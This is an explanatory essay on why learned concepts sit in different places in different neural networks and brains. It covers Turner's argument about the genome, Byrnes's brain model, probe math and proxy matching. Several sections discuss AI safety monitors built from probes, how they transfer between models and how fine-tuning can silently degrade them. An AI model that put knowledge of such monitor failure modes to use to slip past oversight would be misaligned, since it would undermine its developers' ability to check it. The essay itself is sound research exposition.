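# Where the comparison between random seeds in AI models and differences between individual brains breaks down

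## The comparison between random seeds and individual brains

Artificial neural networks and human brains both acquire most of their abilities by learning, and two learners with the same ability may store it in different places. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have used this similarity to argue about what evolution could build into people. If the concept of death sits among different neurons in every brain, genes cannot carry an instruction that connects "the death neurons" to fear. Some people argue that AI designers face the same problem. A designer may want to trigger an alarm or a reward whenever a model uses a certain concept, but nobody can say before training where the model will store it.

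### Weights, activations and readouts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the outputs. In a network that labels photographs, one weight might set how strongly a patch of green counts toward the label "frog". The weights start out as random values, which a computer generates from a single number called the seed. The seed usually also fixes the order of the training examples. Two training runs with the same code and data but different seeds will end with different weights, even if the finished networks label photographs equally well.

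Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input. A list of 1,000 activations can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, so researchers can look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. For example, they can average a language model's activations over a hundred messages about fraud and over a hundred messages about other topics, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is an estimate of the concept direction for fraud, the direction in which activations shift when the concept is present.

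A readout is any circuit or classifier that takes internal activity as input and signals whether a concept is present. Software that measures how far a message's activations lie along the fraud direction is a readout, and so would be a group of neurons in someone's brain that fired whenever that person thought about death. A probe is a readout that researchers fit to a trained model with labelled examples, such as those two hundred messages, each marked "fraud" or "not fraud". Steering means altering the activations to push the model toward a concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers three families of language models and reports that the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered best, so speaking of "the" direction for a concept is a simplification.

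Two numbers describe how well a readout works. If it scores a random fraud message above a random harmless one 93% of the time, its AUROC is 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the readout flags at its set threshold. A readout with a high AUROC can still be useless because it raises too many false alarms. For example, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 2% raises 20,000 false alarms a day if it handles a million harmless messages daily.

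### Turner's argument from AI to the genome

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument about genes in 2022, starting with an example from AI. Suppose someone wants to build an AI that values trees by writing a rule that counts the trees in the AI's learned picture of the world. That picture does not exist before training. Even if the AI will learn a fairly human concept of a tree, nobody knows which circuits will encode it or in what form, so nobody can write a rule in advance that will reliably extract the tree count from the network's activations.

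Turner then considered the genome in the designer's role. Genes specify the brain's wiring before a person has learned anything, while the concept of death forms later, from experience, in a place that can't be predicted. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, because that would require knowing the location of a concept that hasn't formed yet. The same constraint applies to any learned concept.

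The constraint does not apply to the senses. Genes determine where retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, grow. In Turner's example, genes could therefore wire a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger a reward. Such a detector responds to a simple cue and needs no learning. Turner's argument rules out innate detectors for things that depend on what a person is thinking, such as cheating on a partner or recognising a sunk cost. He inferred that human values and biases must develop from fairly simple innate machinery, chiefly the brain's learning rules and reward systems, acting on experience. He also framed the problem as a trilemma, and some readers suggested ways evolution might have overcome the constraint.

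Turner argued from a limit on AI designers to a limit on genomes. The modest version of his premise is that nobody can write a reliable readout before training. The bolder version is that people struggle even to scan a trained network and find its "tree" concept. The argument about genes needs only the modest version, because whatever genes do in an adult brain follows instructions fixed beforehand. The bolder version is an empirical claim, and later work on reading trained models has weakened it considerably. Arguing from the genome's limits back to the designer's is circular unless neuroscience independently supports the limit on genomes.

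### Byrnes's division of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a theory that offers some independent support, which an essay in Asterisk explains in plain language. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which by his estimate make up more than 90% of the brain. It begins much like an untrained network, producing little of use at birth, and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes. It sends the learning subsystem rewards and other signals that shape what it learns.

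The mouse's reaction to birds illustrates this division. An expanding dark blob overhead often means a bird of prey, and the mouse runs. The visual cortex may well develop neurons that respond to such blobs, but which neurons do so depends on learning, so the genome cannot attach the escape reflex to them. Mammals have a separate and largely innate visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which detects motion, faces and threats without first needing the cortex to process them. The *Asterisk* essay also gives the example of a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague and feels shame. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit produces much of that feeling, but no innate circuit represents "admired colleague". Byrnes proposes a way for learned concepts to trigger innate signals, which is needed because the steering subsystem has no advance information about where those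 concepts will be.

As evidence, the essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution did most of its detailed wiring there, but it falls well short of proof, and the essay itself calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Turner's conclusion does not need all of Byrnes's theory. He treated a cortex that learns from scratch as sufficient for his conclusion, but thought genes might be unable to locate learned concepts even without one. His conclusion does require that the locations of learned things vary from one learner to the next, and researchers have measured this variation in both networks and brains.

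### Networks that differ only in their seed

Arithmetic alone guarantees some of the variation between networks. Take a layer that computes y = W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, and σ is a function that acts on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of the units. Then W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), so the shuffled network gives the same output for every input. A layer of 96 units has 96! orderings, about 10¹⁵⁰, and nothing in ordinary training favours one over another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, give this symmetry as one reason why retrained models are hard to compare. If an instruction says to "connect the alarm to unit 17", that unit will have the same role in two runs only by chance.

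It is less obvious whether networks agree once shuffling is set aside. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten instances of a nine-layer image classifier on the same pictures in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten classified objects into ten categories with 84.4% to 85.9% accuracy. The researchers showed each network 1,000 test images and measured, in each layer, how far apart the activations were for every pair of images, which gives 499,500 distances per layer. The similarity score for two networks was the share of variance their distances had in common. Scores were high in the first layer, but by the last layer the average had fallen to 44%. For a second network design it fell to 71%, and for ten instances of AlexNet, trained on a much larger image collection, it fell to 62% at its lowest.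 Changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training on a separate set of images from the same categories.

When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the ten averages, agreement in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. The networks arranged the categories in much the same way relative to one another and differed mainly on individual images within a category. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find the concept "frog", but the measure is largely insensitive to shuffled units, so two networks could score close to 100% while representing "frog" in entirely different units.

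Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports a share of nearly 6% after 300,000 training steps, under one particular threshold for counting a match. Removing these neurons disturbed the models' predictions, whereas removing all the others changed little.

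Attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, show a similar mixture. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Heads that attend to the previous word tended to emerge around the thousandth training step, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. Bali and colleagues retrained small models up to 50 times per design and searched each new model for the closest match to every head. The best match was usually at a similar depth, but in one eight-layer design the average match score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer adds to, was comparatively stable.

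The same kinds of components recur at roughly the same depth across seeds, but mostly not in the same exact units. Concept directions also recur, in a sense. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes transferred between independently trained models kept most of their performance. But transferring a probe requires a mapping between the two models' activations, which researchers can fit only once both models exist.

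Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and size may affect how much networks differ across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of models with different seeds first become more similar and then diverge sharply. Late in training, the predictions of larger models converge again faster, while those of the smaller models never do. This result concerns outputs, so it only hints that the internals of large models might differ less.

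### How far the place of an area varies between people

Brain scanners cannot single out the neurons that carry an abstract concept, so the evidence from people concerns larger patches of cortex that respond more to one category of image than to others. Reading is a good test case because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a dedicated area for it. For the preprint *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability* (2025), Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues scanned 82 children and 14 adults while they looked at text, invented letters, faces, objects and limbs. They found a text-selective area in 70 of the children and 13 of the adults, then projected these areas onto one standard brain surface.

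No point on that surface fell inside the text area of every participant, and none fell inside everyone's face area either.

| Area | Highest overlap at any one point, children | Highest overlap at any one point, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 25.7% | 67.1% |
| Faces | 46.2% | 78.6% |

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether the text area could be found at a fixed location. They applied four standard outlines of the area, two from their own group averages and two from published work, to individual participants. On average, none of the four picked out cortex that preferred text.

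Some of this variation is measurement error. When the same researchers located each person's text area twice, using two different tasks, the two outlines scored only 0.465 on an overlap scale where 1 is perfect. Size also distorts the comparison. In *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, which predicts each of 19 people's areas from the other 18, larger areas overlapped much better than small ones, and areas selective for written characters overlapped least. The true differences between people are therefore probably smaller than the raw figures, though scanning error can hardly account for all of them.

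The location of the brain's response to words is also similar across people at a coarse scale. In *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, all 45 participants had a peak response to words within the same broad region, 20 of them in one groove and the rest on the ridges beside it. Agreement between brains also weakens further along the visual pathway, much as agreement between the image classifiers weakened with depth. In *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas*, a post-mortem study, two areas further along the pathway varied far more between brains than the earliest visual areas did. The exact location of the text area doesn't seem to matter much for performance either. In *Anatomy of the Visual Word Form Area in Dyslexia*, Mitchell, Yablonski and colleagues (2026) found in 84 children that the area's size was associated with reading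 ability but its location was not. This is a fair parallel to the ten image classifiers, which had near-identical accuracy but differed internally.

Even the broad region where a concept forms may vary too much between people for genes to target it. Turner considered the idea that the concept of a person always forms at a similar position relative to simpler visual concepts. He objected that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location in sighted people would miss the concept in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others depended on it. The measurements described here don't establish how precisely "person" or "death" is placed. But if a patch of cortex large enough to show up in a scanner varies this much in position, the particular neurons behind an abstract idea are unlikely to be more predictable.

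### Where the designer's position may differ

The comparison holds on its central point. Learning determines what a system can do but not exactly where in the system it happens, so an instruction that picks a location beforehand will usually pick the wrong one. Genes face this problem, and so does an engineer who ties an alarm to a chosen unit before pretraining, the long first stage of training from random weights.

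Unlike the genome, engineers seldom have to act before learning begins, and AI systems present them with options and problems that brains do not. Every brain grows and learns separately, whereas a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies with identical weights, so a concept direction found in one copy is the same in all the others. A designer can also wait until training has finished, run labelled examples through the model and fit a probe to the resulting activations.

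The remaining difference, succession, may work against the designer. Developers fine-tune their models, training them further on a smaller dataset, and eventually replace them. A probe fitted to one version may work less well on the next, possibly without anyone noticing. A replacement pretrained from scratch starts from new random weights, so Turner's argument applies again until someone inspects the new model.

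## What must be fixed before learning, and how to test whether a difference matters

A designer shares the genome's problem only if the readout has to exist before the concept does. A little notation makes that condition exact and lets us check whether a difference between brains and AI systems, such as the existence of identical copies, affects the problem.

### The constraint as an order of events

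Let s stand for everything that varies from one learner to the next. For a network this is the seed, and for a brain it covers chance differences in growth and experience. Learning under s produces a network whose activations on an input x form a list of n numbers, hₛ(x). The simplest readout uses another list of n numbers, w, and a threshold t, and classifies the concept as present when w · hₛ(x) > t. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Let A(w, s) be the AUROC of the readout w on the network that s produces.

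An engineer who can examine the finished network picks the best w for that particular network. Averaged over all the networks that training might produce, the engineer achieves

Eₛ[ max_w A(w, s) ].

An instruction written before learning has to use the same w whatever network results, so the most it can achieve is

max_w Eₛ[ A(w, s) ].

Choosing w before seeing s can never do better than choosing it afterward, and the gap between the two expressions is the loss from choosing early. Genes that wire a readout directly to a learned concept must use a single w, set without knowledge of s. The gap disappears when the signal arrives at the same place in every learner, as signals from the eye do.

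The constraint is limited in two ways. In his essay *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner accepts that genes help to specify the whole adult brain, including its concepts, but indirectly, as an engineer specifies a trained network by choosing the training algorithm and the data. He denies only that genes can wire a detector directly to a learned concept. The constraint also assumes that w refers to places. It would not apply to an instruction to search the trained network for whatever responds to certain examples, because that would settle w after learning.

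The shuffling symmetry makes the constraint quite severe for artificial networks. Every ordering of a layer's units is equally likely, so shuffling the entries of w leaves its average performance unchanged, and choosing particular units in advance gains nothing. A readout that weights all units equally is unaffected by shuffling, but it measures only the layer's total activity. Cortex has no exact counterpart to this symmetry, because genes give different regions different connections. The nearest equivalent is a set of neurons of the same type within one small patch.

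### Three questions to ask of any scheme

The two expressions differ in when somebody sets w and in how many networks it must serve. They leave out what happens to the network afterwards. For any proposed monitor or reward, then, one can ask:

1. Was the readout fixed before or after the concept formed?
2. How many different networks must it serve?
3. Does the network change after the readout is fitted?

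| Case | Before or after the concept formed? | How many different networks? | Does the network change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome wiring a reward to a learned concept | Before | Every brain that carries the genes | Yes, throughout life |
| Monitor on a released model | After | One, however many copies are running | Not until the developer updates it |
| Reward in fine-tuning | After, if the concept formed in pretraining | One at the start, then each altered version of it | Yes, and the reward itself drives the change |
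| Reward in pretraining | Before, if engineers set it at the start of the run | One, but nobody knows in advance which | Yes, at every step |

The monitor on a released model has the least in common with the genome. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors for Google's Gemini language models. The seed that creates a problem like the genome's is the one used to train the model. Probes have their own seeds, which set the random start of the fitting, but these matter little. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 seeds. Picking the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a middling one, lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003.

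A reward applied during fine-tuning has an advantage, because the concept already has a location in the network. One experiment suggests that a change of seed matters much less at this stage than at the start of pretraining. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, from 15 different seeds on one frozen pretrained network. The weight changes of any two adapters were orthogonal, but their effects on the activations grew more alike with depth, with agreement rising from 0.355 after one layer to 0.595 after sixteen and 0.860 at the layer that fed the readout. Pairing an adapter with the readout from another seed lowered performance by 0.0012, which was less than the ordinary spread between seeds. The shared network seems to have kept the coordinates stable across seeds. Fine-tuning that alters the original weights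 might keep them less stable.

A reward set at the start of pretraining is the closest analogue to the genome. Engineers can still pause the run and inspect the model, which a genome cannot do. If they then revise the reward, it no longer counts as set beforehand.

### A worked example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer produces 4,096 activations, as in the open language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and that these vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. When the concept is present, the activations shift by 4 standard deviations along a concept direction v of length 1, which is a strong signal.

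Let the readout w also have length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between w and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Without the concept, readout scores follow a bell curve centred on 0. With it, the centre moves to 4c. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one therefore has a mean of 4c and a standard deviation of √2, and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

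AUROC = Φ(4c/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A readout fitted perfectly to the finished network has c = 1, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.83), or about 0.998. A direction w fixed in advance can be treated as one of 4,096 axes at right angles to one another. The squared cosines between v and these axes add up to 1, so if training favours none of them, each squared cosine averages 1/4,096 and the typical cosine has a size of 1/64. The AUROC is then about 0.52 if w leans towards v and about 0.48 if it leans away. Both are equally likely, so the average over seeds is 0.5, the same as guessing.

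Fitting is never perfect in practice because examples are limited. If researchers estimate v by subtracting the average of m harmless examples from the average of m positive ones, random error in the averages makes the estimate less accurate, and the cosine falls to roughly 4/√(16 + 8,192/m).

| Readout | Cosine with the concept | AUROC | Share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
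| Fitted, unlimited examples | 1 | 0.998 | 95% |
| Fitted, 1,000 examples of each kind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 82% |
| Fitted, 100 examples of each kind | 0.40 | 0.87 | 24% |
| Fixed in advance, leaning towards v | 1/64 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| Fixed in advance, leaning away from v | −1/64 | 0.48 | 0.8% |

A fitted readout can also look much better than it is. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not any signal exists. The paper therefore scores its probe only on examples held back from the fitting, and reruns the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what the probe would score by chance. The AUROCs in the table are for held-back examples.

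Guessing more directions in advance would hardly help. The best of a million random directions fixed before training would typically reach a cosine of about 0.08 and an AUROC just under 0.6, and researchers would still have to inspect the network to identify it.

The example assumes that a direction fixed in advance carries no information about v. Random directions do tend to be nearly at right angles to one another. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used random vectors as a baseline, and in a cluster analysis they merged at cosine distances of 0.965 to 1.006, where 1 is a right angle. Whether two trained networks are as unrelated as two random directions has to be tested. The example also assumes equal variation in every direction, which is certainly false for real networks, and dropping that assumption would change the AUROCs in the table.

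### Moving a component between networks unchanged

One test is to plug a component that works in one network into another that differs only in its seed. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues did this with autoencoders in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the list. The researchers trained five autoencoders from different seeds on each of four image collections, then joined encoders from one training run to decoders from another with no further training.

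A decoder rebuilt images with an average squared error of 1.58 thousandths when paired with its own encoder, and 100.56 thousandths, about 64 times larger, when paired with an encoder from another seed. For variational autoencoders, whose training discourages gaps between codes, the error rose from 2.84 to 91.27 thousandths, and the decoders often produced plausible images of the wrong thing. If a reward's readout failed in the same way, the reward would respond confidently to some other concept.

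Moschella and colleagues had a simple explanation for the failure. When they trained an autoencoder with only two internal numbers several times on handwritten digits, the digits formed much the same pattern each time, but the pattern was turned or flipped. Distances between images were nearly the same across runs while the coordinates were not. The researchers therefore replaced each image's coordinates with its cosines to a fixed set of example images, called anchors:

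r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))].

Rotating or flipping the whole pattern leaves all these cosines unchanged. Autoencoders trained with this description had a somewhat higher error before any swap, 2.78 thousandths, but swapping decoders raised it only to 8.16 thousandths. The paper describes the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude, but the errors it reports for swapped decoders imply a factor of 5 to 35.

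This result shows that the best component for one network fails in another. It leaves open whether a single component could work for all of them, since a decoder trained on many seeds at once might find a compromise. The shuffling symmetry partly rules this out, because no such compromise can rely on particular units. Rebuilding an image is also much harder than detecting one concept, so a readout might still work in another network where a decoder fails.

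Classifiers offer a closer comparison. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of one pretrained language model and moved them to another. On a task of sorting questions by type, the score fell from 91.7 to 21.5 out of 100, and they judged the moved classifiers comparable to random guessing across all the text tasks. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same width and depth, so the probes could be moved without any adjustment, but they performed at chance. In both studies, the language models differed in more than their seeds.

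Bakker and Louizos had much more success with probes that read angular distances to a few hundred anchors. When moved to a new model, these probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC across trivia questions, safety monitoring and mathematics. Independently trained models evidently represent the relationships between examples in much the same way, even when their coordinates have nothing in common. In his doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Maiorca reports that researchers can similarly align the geometric structure of brain scans from different people who take in the same stimuli. A genome can't use this similarity by specifying coordinates, because the anchors' positions are unknown until the network exists and somebody runs the anchors through it.

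### Taking each difference alone

Suppose an engineer chooses the readout w before pretraining, and a company later runs a million identical copies of the finished model. Every copy has the same concept direction, so the angle between w and that direction is the same in all of them. In the worked example, either all million copies have an AUROC of 0.52 or all have 0.48. Among a million separately trained networks, about half would be above 0.5 and half below. The expected AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Training many networks and keeping one in which w happens to work is also hopeless, because an AUROC of 0.76 requires a cosine of 0.25, sixteen times the typical value, and the chance of that in any one run is below one in 10⁵⁰.

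Evolution tests wiring instructions over many generations, but selection can improve w only if some choices of w work better than others when averaged over many brains. If the concept's direction varied without any pattern, every w would average an AUROC of 0.5 and selection could not improve it. If the direction were partly consistent from brain to brain, selection could find the consistent part. In the example, a cosine of 0.25 between w and the concept's direction in a typical brain would give an AUROC of 0.76, and a cosine of 0.5 would give 0.92. How tightly the genome is constrained therefore depends on how consistently brains place a given concept. Turner allowed for a small chance of exceptions. After a discussion with another researcher, he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%.

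Suppose instead that a company trains a thousand networks from a thousand seeds, and the engineer can wait for enough examples to fit a separate readout to each one. All thousand readouts reach about 0.998, although no two point the same way. Bakker and Louizos give a small real example. They fitted ordinary probes separately to six language models to detect responses that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and the average AUROC was 0.965 on one collection of prompts and 0.886 on another. They also transferred a probe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. The transferred probe scored 0.524 even with anchors, whereas probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the model contained predictive information that the transferred probe failed to detect.

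Engineers who wait can also reuse work done on other models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between the word vectors of different Llama 3 models and used it to transfer steering directions from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. In most cases the transferred directions had similar effects to the originals. Fitting the map required both models to exist already.

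Identical copies save money because one fitted readout works for all of them. The saving is smaller when the concept concerns the input, such as whether a message is about fraud, because the same labelled messages can be run through every new network. It is larger when the concept concerns the model's own conduct, because each network gives different responses, which need fresh labels. Bakker and Louizos had to collect the responses of all six models and label them separately.

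Later changes to a network can degrade a readout even if the engineer fitted it after learning and for that network alone. In the worked example, if further training turned the concept direction by 60 degrees, a frozen readout would drop from 0.998 to 0.92, and at 90 degrees it would perform at chance. Refitting the readout would restore its performance.

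## How a genome can specify a search instead of a location

An instruction to search the brain for whatever responds to a cue avoids the loss from choosing a location early. The genome has to encode general rules for forming circuits anyway. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that it can hold only a tiny fraction of the information needed to list the connections of an arbitrary brain circuit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Naming one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so naming one for each of some 100 trillion synapses would take about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome has.

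This shortage of space is separate from the problem Turner described. One address takes only 36 bits, which easily fits in a genome, but no single address is right for every brain. A search rule might take far more bits and still be the better choice.

### Turner's trilemma

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argued that at least one of these claims must be true:

1. The problem of locating learned concepts is solvable for AI designers, and the genome solved it.
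2. The genome solved it in some way that AI designers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

Turner defended the third claim. He thought either the first or the third would matter enormously for AI alignment. If the first is true, designers would have a working method to copy. If the third is true, people come to care about family and friends without an innate circuit that detects thoughts about them, and designers might learn from how that happens.

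He did not rule out workarounds. He first put the chance that evolution had built a circuit to detect thoughts about other people below 4%. He settled on a 3% chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events, partly because of a criticism the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, had treated pecking in chicks as innate. Lehrman traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and argued that the word "innate" does not explain how a behaviour develops.

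Readers of the essay and other researchers have proposed several ways around the constraint, and they differ in what the genome has to supply.

### Searching for whatever responds to a few examples

One reader offered a deliberately crude scheme in which genes encode ten images of trees. Once the brain has matured, an innate circuit runs through the images, finds the neuron that responds to them most strongly and connects it to a reward. The reader thought that genes might really encode a few conditions the concept has to satisfy, not pictures. The conditions can be vague because they only have to pick out one concept from those the brain has already formed. For death, they might be that it follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act.

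The 4,096-unit example from the previous section shows when such a search could work. If a single unit carries the concept and its activation rises by 4 standard deviations when the concept is present, its average over ten examples is about 4 standard deviations above baseline. The highest average among the other 4,095 units is about 1.2, so the search almost never fails. With a single example, it would succeed slightly less than two-thirds of the time. But if the concept is spread evenly over all the units, each one rises by only a sixteenth of a standard deviation and has an AUROC of 0.52. The circuit would then have to adjust thousands of connections together, and ten examples with the concept and ten without would raise its AUROC to only about 0.65.

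Nobody has shown an animal's brain searching in this way with stored examples, so the proposal rests on its plausibility. The search would typically fail by settling on a related concept, because ten images of trees also excite whatever responds to greenery or the outdoors. The reader compared the scheme to a simple approach to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it internally represents. In that approach, researchers train a reporter on cases that people can check and hope that it generalises. The reader expected this to work for many current networks, but doubted that it would work for a far more capable system with concepts unlike ours.

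Another participant in the discussion objected that cultures understand death very differently and that children often have to be told death is bad. If an aversion to death were hardwired, children should acquire it as soon as they learn the concept. The proposal's author replied that cultures agree on the parts that matter, such as that a dead lion can't kill you, but conceded that fear of death might follow from other fears.

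Turner's objection seems more serious to me than the one about culture, if only because it applies to nearly every abstract concept.

Turner raised the more general difficulty that illness, unconsciousness and powerlessness are learned concepts too, so genes would have to locate them first. This regress stops only at cues that an innate circuit can recognise without learning.

### Proxy matching

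Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, proposes a mechanism that starts from such cues, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. In his account, genes build a crude detector in an evolutionarily older part of the brain. While the animal is young, its newer learning areas form their own, much better representation of the same thing. The two circuits tend to fire together, and this correlation lets the innate wiring find and connect to the learned circuit, which then takes over.

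A standard learning rule shows why a poor detector can be enough. Let p be 1 when the innate detector fires and 0 otherwise, let p̄ be its average, and let h(x) be the activity of the learning area. After each experience x, the connections w change by

Δw = η(p − p̄)h(x),

where η sets the speed of learning. Over many experiences, w comes to point along the difference between the average activity when the detector fires and the average when it does not. Random mistakes by the detector shrink that difference without turning it, so w still points toward the concept, and more experience makes up for the weaker signal.

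In the 4,096-unit example, suppose the concept is present half the time and the detector is equally accurate whether or not the concept is present. The table gives the AUROC of the learned readout.

| Accuracy of the innate detector | 100 experiences of each kind | 1,000 of each kind | 10,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

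The detector's AUROC equals its accuracy, so with enough experience the learned readout w becomes much better than the detector that trained it. This requires the detector's mistakes to be random. If the detector regularly fires at something else, w also turns toward that thing, and more experience only reinforces the error.

Imprinting in birds shows how such a search works and how it can fail. Lorenz hatched greylag geese in an incubator, and the goslings followed him as they would have followed their mother. Under normal conditions, the first large moving thing a gosling sees nearby is nearly always a parent, so a crude cue is good enough.

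Experiments on chicks in the 1980s separated the innate cue from the learning. Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge trained dark-reared chicks by showing them either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, then let them choose between the two. Training shifted the chicks' preference toward the object they had seen, but a day later preferences had moved toward the fowl, even among chicks trained on the box. The chicks responded mainly to the arrangement of the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much as a hen. Damage to a small region of the forebrain impaired the learned preference for a particular object but left the general preference for fowl-like shapes intact. Chicks therefore have at least two systems, as proxy matching requires, but these experiments do not show that the innate system locates the learned one through correlated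 firing.

Human newborns show a similar bias toward faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu reported in 1975 that 40 newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than to follow scrambled versions or a blank outline. Johnson and colleagues later obtained a similar result and found that the response declined after about the first month. Johnson and John Morton proposed that an innate mechanism directs babies' attention to faces, and that a separate learning system becomes expert through the resulting experience. This account requires less than Cannell's because the innate mechanism only has to direct the baby's gaze and never has to connect to the learned face circuit.

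The innate cue is probably very crude, something like three dark blobs in a triangle. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and colleagues have argued that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. In a 2017 study, Vincent Reid and colleagues projected three dots of light through the womb to 39 fetuses in the last months of pregnancy. The fetuses turned toward the upright pattern 40 times and toward the inverted one 14 times, though other researchers have criticised the methods.

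Two experiments with monkeys help separate what is innate from what is learned. Yoichi Sugita raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see faces. They still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects, and could distinguish between individual faces, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they had trouble telling apart faces of the other kind. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques without exposure to faces and found that the usual face-selective patches of cortex did not form, although patches selective for hands did. The innate preference evidently survives without the learned face patches, which need experience of faces to form.

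Turner doubted that any of this bears on his claim, because imprinting relies on sights and sounds, which genes can already reach, and so does not show a genome locating an abstract concept. He asked what proxy could reliably pick out "someone is cheating me", and found every candidate implausible. Cannell suggests that in jealousy, simple cues first connect attraction to a particular person. Other innate cues of human interest, such as eye gaze, laughter and touch, then help connect jealousy to the thought that this person is attracted to someone else. He also cites people's anger at inanimate objects as evidence for this method, since one would expect such mistakes if a crude cue trained the response. The explanation fits what we see, but it would probably also have fitted quite different observations.

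Another reader pointed out that imprinting is consistent with two arrangements. The innate cue might connect to the learned concept, as Cannell supposes, or it might only trigger a reward, after which ordinary trial-and-error learning produces both the concept and the behaviour. In the second arrangement, the brain doesn't have to find the concept. The chick experiments do not establish which arrangement is right.

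### Byrnes's thought assessors

Byrnes proposes how an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea such as "admired colleague". In his model, the steering subsystem contains circuits with fixed inputs and outputs, such as those for salivation, stress hormones and tears. For each of these signals, the learning subsystem contains a thought assessor, a small predictor that learns during life to forecast the signal from the person's thoughts. Byrnes suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors.

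The salivation assessor, for example, receives connections from many parts of the learned world model. At first it predicts nothing useful. When food reaches the mouth, an innate circuit sends a signal g, which amounts to a correction: you should have been salivating already. The assessor's connections then change roughly as

Δw = η(g − w · h(x))h(x).

The bracketed term is the prediction error. If thoughts about restaurants often precede food, learning increases the weight on their activity, and eventually reading a menu makes a person's mouth water. Genes fix the output end of the assessor and the source of g, while learning determines which thoughts drive the assessor. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify where those thoughts are represented, which varies between brains.

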